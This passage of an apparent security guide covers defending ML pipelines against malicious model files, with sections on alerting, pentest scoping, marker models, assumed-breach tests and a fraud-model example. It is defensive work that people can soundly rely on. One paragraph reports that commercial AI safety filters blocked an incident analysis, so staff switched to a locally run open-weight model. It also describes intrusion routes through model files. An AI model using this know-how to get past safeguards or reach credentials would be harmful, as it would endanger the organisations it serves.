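People try unfamiliar models in notebooks, and those notebooks can often read the full training data because the same people later train on it. An organization can separate the two activities by giving data scientists a small sample or artificial records for experiments and letting only scheduled training jobs with approved models read the full dataset.

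If an experiment notebook is given only a small sample of artificial patient records, malicious code that runs in it might find 500 of those instead of two million real ones. This is an inference from the design, not a test result. The benefit disappears if the sample contains real records or if the notebook can start training jobs under an identity with more permissions.

Replacing real data with artificial records may cause serious problems, because a model that works on artificial records can fail on real ones. Data scientists will sometimes need the real data to find out why. An organization could begin by replacing only its most sensitive datasets.

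### Telling an intrusion from a training job

Heavy use of data and processors is normal in training, so alerts based on either would mostly be false alarms. Microsoft adds that when a compromised container requests cloud credentials, the request looks routine in the logs.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, compared each stage of the July breach with its detection rules and recommends watching for four outcomes. The right-hand column in the table is an inference from what training jobs normally do, not part of Elastic's comparison.

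| Outcome to watch for | What happened in July | What training normally does |
|---|---|---|
| A worker starts a command shell or a download program | A dataset made a worker run commands | May start one during setup, but rarely while reading a model |
| A program collects credentials | The agents gathered keys and tokens from the workers | Reads the one or two credentials it needs |
| Someone uses those credentials in a new way | The agents tested permissions and read stored secrets | Makes the same few requests on every run |
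| A program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data | The agents exchanged commands through public services | Contacts known storage and the model registry |

This list has an advantage because none of the outcomes depends on how much data a job reads. Elastic also advises against ignoring alerts just because an approved program caused them, since malicious code in a model runs as part of such a program. An organization can silence specific harmless events, such as repeated package installations on a build server, and keep the four alerts active everywhere.

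Elastic gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and its demonstration replayed the breach using public information and made-up data. ModelShield provides some indirect evidence. It reports theft only if it detects a connected sequence, such as a program reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside server, and it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models. Ali and Case say that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier tool, which looked for single events, were harmless. But ModelShield monitored models while they loaded and made predictions, not during training, and Elastic warns that attackers can evade rules based on sequences more easily than rules based on a single outcome.

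Records of scheduled jobs would also have helped the investigator who mistook Wood's intrusion for a training job. With each job's owner, dataset and output location on record, an investigator can quickly check whether a job was running on the machine and whether it had any reason to open the connection.

Alerts also need to be reviewed. Hugging Face first noticed the July breach through a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and connects related ones. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials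 in the logs from leaving the company.

### Priorities for a small team and a large one

A small team, such as five data scientists without a security specialist, should begin with settings that cost nothing to maintain. A large organization should begin with permissions, because among hundreds of users somebody will eventually load a malicious file. The order in the table is a judgment based on cost and the strength of the evidence. A dash means the control is probably not worth a small team's time.

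| Control | Small team | Large organization | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date libraries, restricted loading on, custom code off | 1 | 2 | Restricted loading: tested. Refusing custom code: reasoning |
| Isolated machine for new models | 2 | 3 | Partly tested, on shared platforms |
| Safetensors wherever available | 3 | 4 | Format analysis and independent review |
| Narrow permissions, no access to the host's identity | 4 | 1 | Researchers' tests and the July breach |
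| Exact versions, from a mirror in a large organization | 5 | 5 | Reasoning, though hashes reliably detect changes |
| Blocked outbound traffic | 6 | 6 | Reasoning |
| Training data kept away from experiments | – | 7 | Reasoning |
| Alerts for Elastic's four outcomes | 7 | 8 | Mostly reasoning |
| Signatures on the organization's own models | – | 9 | Reasoning |
| Scanners | 8 | 10 | Tested, with very uneven results |

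A company should change the order to fit its situation. A company that serves its own fine-tuned models to customers might move signatures up to fourth place, and one that depends on YOLO or flair has more use for scanners and PickleBall than the table suggests. For most other companies, scanners come last despite all the testing done on them, because a team that loads safetensors and refuses custom code has few files left for a pickle scanner to check.

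## What penetration tests and red-team engagements should cover

Testers may attack only the systems their client has agreed to in writing. Clients often list those systems as network addresses, web applications and office computers, so a test can omit the ML environment without anyone deciding to exclude it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises clients to identify the worst outcome their use of AI could lead to and have the testers simulate it as fully as the agreed scope allows. An insurer, for example, might worry most about someone replacing the model that detects false claims. Working backward from that outcome shows which machines and accounts the test has to include.

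### Assets that a scope often omits

Hawkins names four main targets in a training environment: notebooks, the cloud machines that run training jobs, the storage for their output, and the model registry. A test of model files should also cover the company's accounts on public hubs and the machines that serve finished models.

| Asset | Why a scope may omit it | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|
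| Accounts on model hubs | They are on another company's site | Who can publish under the company's name, and has a stranger registered it? |
| Model registry and its storage | It looks like ordinary file storage | Who can replace a model that other machines load? |
| Notebooks | Individual employees start them | Can a newly downloaded model run code there, and what could that code read? |
| Training clusters | Some machines exist for only a few hours | What can a training job reach besides its own data? |
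| Serving machines | An application test may stop at the web page in front of them | Would they load an altered model, and would anyone notice? |
| Service accounts | No person logs in with them | What can each account do that its job doesn't require? |

The question about hub accounts is easy to answer. Someone can search the main hubs for the company's name and compare the results with a list of accounts the company owns. That comparison could have exposed the accounts Wood registered in companies' names.

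A client that can't test everything in the table should start with the machine that first loads outside models and the service account it uses, because these largely determine what malicious code could steal.

The wording of the scope also matters. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used advice on software security, draws on NIST's advice for generative AI in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). NIST recommends specifying the stage of the system's life, the source of the risk, and whether the test concerns the model, its infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. A scope worded only as "the fraud model" could be taken to mean just typing questions into the model. "The loading of outside models on the training cluster, including the cluster's service accounts" is much harder to misread.

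### How often tests include AI systems

The most relevant survey, Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), suggests that many testers examine AI systems only on request. Of the 158 security practitioners who responded in June, 26% regularly tested AI systems or applications built on language models, and another 49% did so when a client or colleague specifically asked. About a third included risks from employees' unauthorized use of AI, which could cover a data scientist who downloads a model without approval.

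These figures may be too high for the whole profession, because every respondent used AI-assisted testing tools. The published results also don't separate tests of chatbots from tests of training clusters or model files. According to the page for *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems from the training company SANS, existing surveys rarely show which AI assets organizations protect.

Broader surveys suggest that gaps in scope are common. In a survey reported in *Firms test just 32% of attack surface, study finds* (Williams, 2026), 200 American security leaders said they tested about a third of the systems an intruder could attack. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of security chiefs had limited insight into how their organizations used AI, so they would struggle to list all their AI assets. The first survey comes from Synack and the research firm Omdia.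 Synack and Pentera both sell security testing, so they benefit from the conclusion that companies test too little.

### Why tests of a model's answers miss this route

Many people use "AI red teaming" to mean sending a model difficult or deceptive requests and examining its answers. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page describes red teaming of language models in roughly this way. Such a test can show that a chatbot reveals private information or ignores its rules.

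Tests of a model's answers begin after a program has loaded the model. If the file contained malicious code, that code may already have run, copied the machine's credentials and stopped. The answers can still be entirely normal, as they were with the Keras models that Wood and Walker presented. A model could therefore pass thousands of these tests even though loading it had given an intruder access.

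OWASP's guidance covers more than a model's answers, but a buyer has to read it carefully. Its red-teaming guide includes malware in model files in the first phase, model evaluation. Yet all eight groups of tasks in that phase's detailed checklist concern the model's behavior or what someone can extract from it. The relevant checks appear later, under system evaluation, where OWASP lists deserialization flaws, the model's source and the security of container images. OWASP also notes that common testing tools typically assess standalone models or web interfaces. A supplier that runs only those tools and the first checklist would miss a malicious model file.

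OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) covers applications, models, infrastructure and data. One of its 32 test cases is specifically about supply-chain tampering, and most of the others concern the model's behavior or the data it uses.

A client can also buy both an AI security test and a conventional penetration test and still have a gap in coverage. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides, while a conventional tester may regard anything to do with models as the AI specialist's job. OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining the two kinds of test and says the team needs skills in both.

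CREST, a body that accredits testing companies, introduced a standard for testing AI systems in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the standard covers the whole system, including data sources, tools and connected software. Companies must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Accreditation under the new standard should help a client find a supplier skilled in both kinds of testing, but Tarre doesn't list model registries or training clusters among the components covered, so the client should still name them in the contract.

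### Whether to test the model file as a way in

Some testers want to use model files as an entry route. In *Hacking the AI*, a tester who writes as afteractionintel describes getting into a machine by uploading a model, then taking full control with stolen credentials and a badly configured backup tool. The tester argues that most organizations don't test this entry point. Wood's experience also supports testing it. In *Red teaming with ML models* (2023), a post on the blog 5stars217, Wood predicts that ML engineers will fight for exceptions even where a company can block risky formats. If so, only a test will show what people actually load.

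There is less reason to include the route in every red-team engagement. A company that loads only safetensors files from a few publishers, and has disabled custom model code, would spend money attacking a route it has mostly closed. The tester in *Hacking the AI* also says that every step after the upload was a well-known attack pattern, so an ordinary test of that machine could have found most of the same weaknesses.

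Others treat a model as one more piece of outside software. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2025), Australia and seven other countries advise organizations to check AI components "as they would with any other piece of software", and name malicious code in saved models as a specific risk. Janus of HiddenLayer gives similar advice about downloaded models in Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models*. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* applies ordinary software controls, such as signatures and records of origin, to models.

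This approach costs little because a company can use its existing staff and procedures, and the company checks each new model when it arrives rather than once a year. But many supply-chain checks look for package versions with known flaws, so they would miss a newly uploaded malicious model that isn't yet listed. The approach works only if the company's tools open model files and its inventory includes them.

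A third group prefers to start with the intruder already inside. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) explains that the company begins every red-team engagement with an assumed breach, because getting in can use up much of the available time and breaches are "a matter of when, not if". TrustedSec's *Assumed Breach* similarly argues that stealthy break-ins take longer as detection improves, and few clients can pay for months of work. Saunders (2023), in *Rethinking Pen Testing*, recommends assumed breach because most attackers already have credentials or running code, but concedes that traditional network tests are better at finding missing patches.

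The general argument that all three make applies to models only if the testers start on a machine that loads them. A test that starts on an office laptop may reveal nothing about the training cluster. An assumed-breach test also does not show whether the company's loading rules work.

Assuming a breach can leave much more time for testing. Suppose a client buys 20 days and the testers spend the first 12 trying to get someone to load a model. If they have a 30% chance of success, the client would get 2.4 days of testing beyond the first machine on average, compared with 20 in an assumed-breach test. A compromise is to allow five days for the attempt and provide a foothold if it fails, leaving at least 15 days. The ECB's rules allow a similar "leg-up".

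For most companies, the best use of a limited budget is probably a small, harmless test of the rules for loading models, followed by an assumed-breach test in the ML environment. Routine software checks can cover new models between tests. A full attempt to break in through a model makes more sense for a company whose staff often load models from unfamiliar publishers.

### A marker model in the internal registry

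To test the loading rules safely, testers can put a marker model in the company's internal registry. This is a working model with one addition, which records the time, machine and account in an internal log when the file loads. The addition doesn't read credentials, start other programs or contact anything outside the company. A second person should review the model before use, and it should stop writing to the log after an agreed date.

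An empty log could mean that the controls worked or that nobody tried the model. Testers should compare it with the registry's download records and any errors from the loading library to tell whether each person ignored the model, downloaded it without opening it, tried to load it and was blocked, or ran the added code. Before the test, they should load the marker on a spare machine to confirm that it writes to the log.

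If the client's scanner blocks the marker, that is a useful result, and the testers don't need to disguise the file. The client can record the block and then let the marker through by hand to test the next control.

The test does not cover the step where someone chooses a stranger's model on a public hub. A company can study that step safely by using its download records to count how many publishers its staff used in the past year and how many of the models needed pickle or custom model code.

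### An assumed-breach start on a training worker

The second test measures what malicious code could reach. The client starts the testers' program on a machine in a training cluster, under the service account that real training jobs use. The testers then look for credentials and try to reach other systems and copy data out.

AI development environments typically hold real, sensitive data, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*. The client should therefore create dummy records for the testers to find, with the same access rules as the real ones. If the dummy records are easier to reach, the test will exaggerate the danger. Each dummy record can also contain a unique code so that staff can recognize it if it turns up elsewhere.

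A separate copy of the cluster may not have the real permissions, so a reasonable compromise is to test on a real worker that is running no other jobs and forbid the testers from changing any model in use.

### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary incident without touching any systems. The incident might be that a model hub removes a model for containing malicious code, and the company discovers that it fine-tuned that model three weeks ago. The group should include an ML engineer, someone from security, a lawyer and a manager who can stop the service.

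Nexus SecOps' example scenario *SC-021* includes a choice between banning pickle models and loading every model in an isolated container. The tasks expected of analysts include listing the company's models and checking their formats and publishers. OWASP's (2025) guide to responding to AI incidents has a separate part on supply-chain attacks that can provide further questions about containment and recovery.

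In these exercises, people only describe what they think they would do. A facilitator can reduce this problem by having them carry out some harmless tasks. For example, one person could use a file's hash to look for every machine that loaded it, while the others time the search. In one meeting, the company might learn that the search takes four hours or that the records it needs don't exist.

### Permission, bystanders and cleanup

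A client can authorize tests of its own systems, but not of the hub, the hub's other users or a cloud provider. Running code on someone's computer without permission can be a crime, even if the code does no damage. When planning a test, PTP (2024), a testing company that offers its services to the British government, asks whether all parties have authorized it and what to do in an emergency.

Testers who plan to upload anything to a hub should read its current terms of service and get the hub's written consent for anything the terms don't clearly allow. They need this consent even for a private repository, because the hub may still open the files on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with Wiz's private model.

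Publishing a test model also endangers strangers who download it. To limit this risk, Wood had the model's code first contact a server, which supplied the remote-control program only if the request came from the target's network. Strangers who loaded the model would still run the first piece of code. Network addresses also don't always show who owns a machine, particularly in a shared cloud. And testers can lose track of a public file, as happened with some of Wood's test files. A marker in an internal registry avoids these problems, so testers will rarely have a good reason to publish a model that runs code.

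A small control team inside the company should know the test's dates, machines and file hashes so that it can check whether the testers caused an alert. Without this check, staff might mistake a real intruder for part of the test.

Cleanup has to cover copies as well as the original file. A marker may remain in notebook caches, container images and backups. Converting it to another format changes its hash, so testers should search for an identifying name inside the file as well as for the hash. They should delete their accounts and the dummy data, and the client should replace every credential the testers saw. Leftovers can be dangerous, as when CISA's testers got into one organization through an old web shell.

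### Example: a company with a fraud-detection model

The British government's code of practice for AI security includes supply-chain security and testing among its principles, according to Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance*. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes a scenario from the accompanying guide in which a mid-size software company fine-tunes an openly available model and hosts it as a fraud-detection system. The test below is an invented example for such a company, with 250 employees and six data scientists.

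The worst outcome would be the theft of customers' transaction records. The company buys 12 days of testing, and only a control team of two knows the dates. The main scope clause could read:

> The testers may place one marker model in the internal registry. They may run a program on one training worker and try to reach the dummy transactions, the registry, the serving machines and one agreed outside address. They may use any credentials they find, but only against these systems. They may not read real customer records, replace a model in use or publish anything on a public site. The control team may stop the test at any time.

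The marker is a pickle file, which the company's rules forbid. Over two weeks, four of the six data scientists download it and three try to load it. PyTorch's restricted loading stops one of them. The code runs for the other two, because one has an old version of PyTorch and the other has turned the restriction off. The company now has two problems to fix, but with only six people tested, the true share of data scientists for whom the code would run could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

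In the assumed-breach test, the testers start at 9:00 and read the dummy transactions by 9:40. They then try to cross three boundaries where a permission or network rule should stop them. They add a model to the registry but can't connect to the serving machines. At 14:00 they send 100 dummy records to the outside address. Security staff notice the connection at 16:20 and isolate the worker at 17:05.

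The company updates PyTorch, narrows the training account's permissions and blocks outgoing connections. It repeats the test two months later.

| Measure | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists for whom the marker's code ran | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Time to read the dummy transactions | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Boundaries crossed | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Time to detection | 7 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
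| Time from detection to isolation | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

The staff may have been more careful in the retest because they knew about the first marker. A single attempt at each boundary also shows only whether that attempt succeeded, which isn't enough to estimate the probabilities in the earlier path formula. The testers' report should list what they didn't try, such as tampered chat templates, since the OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings.

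Reporting only the number of boundaries crossed would be misleading. That number fell to zero, but the testers could still read the transactions in 40 minutes because a training job needs access to them.
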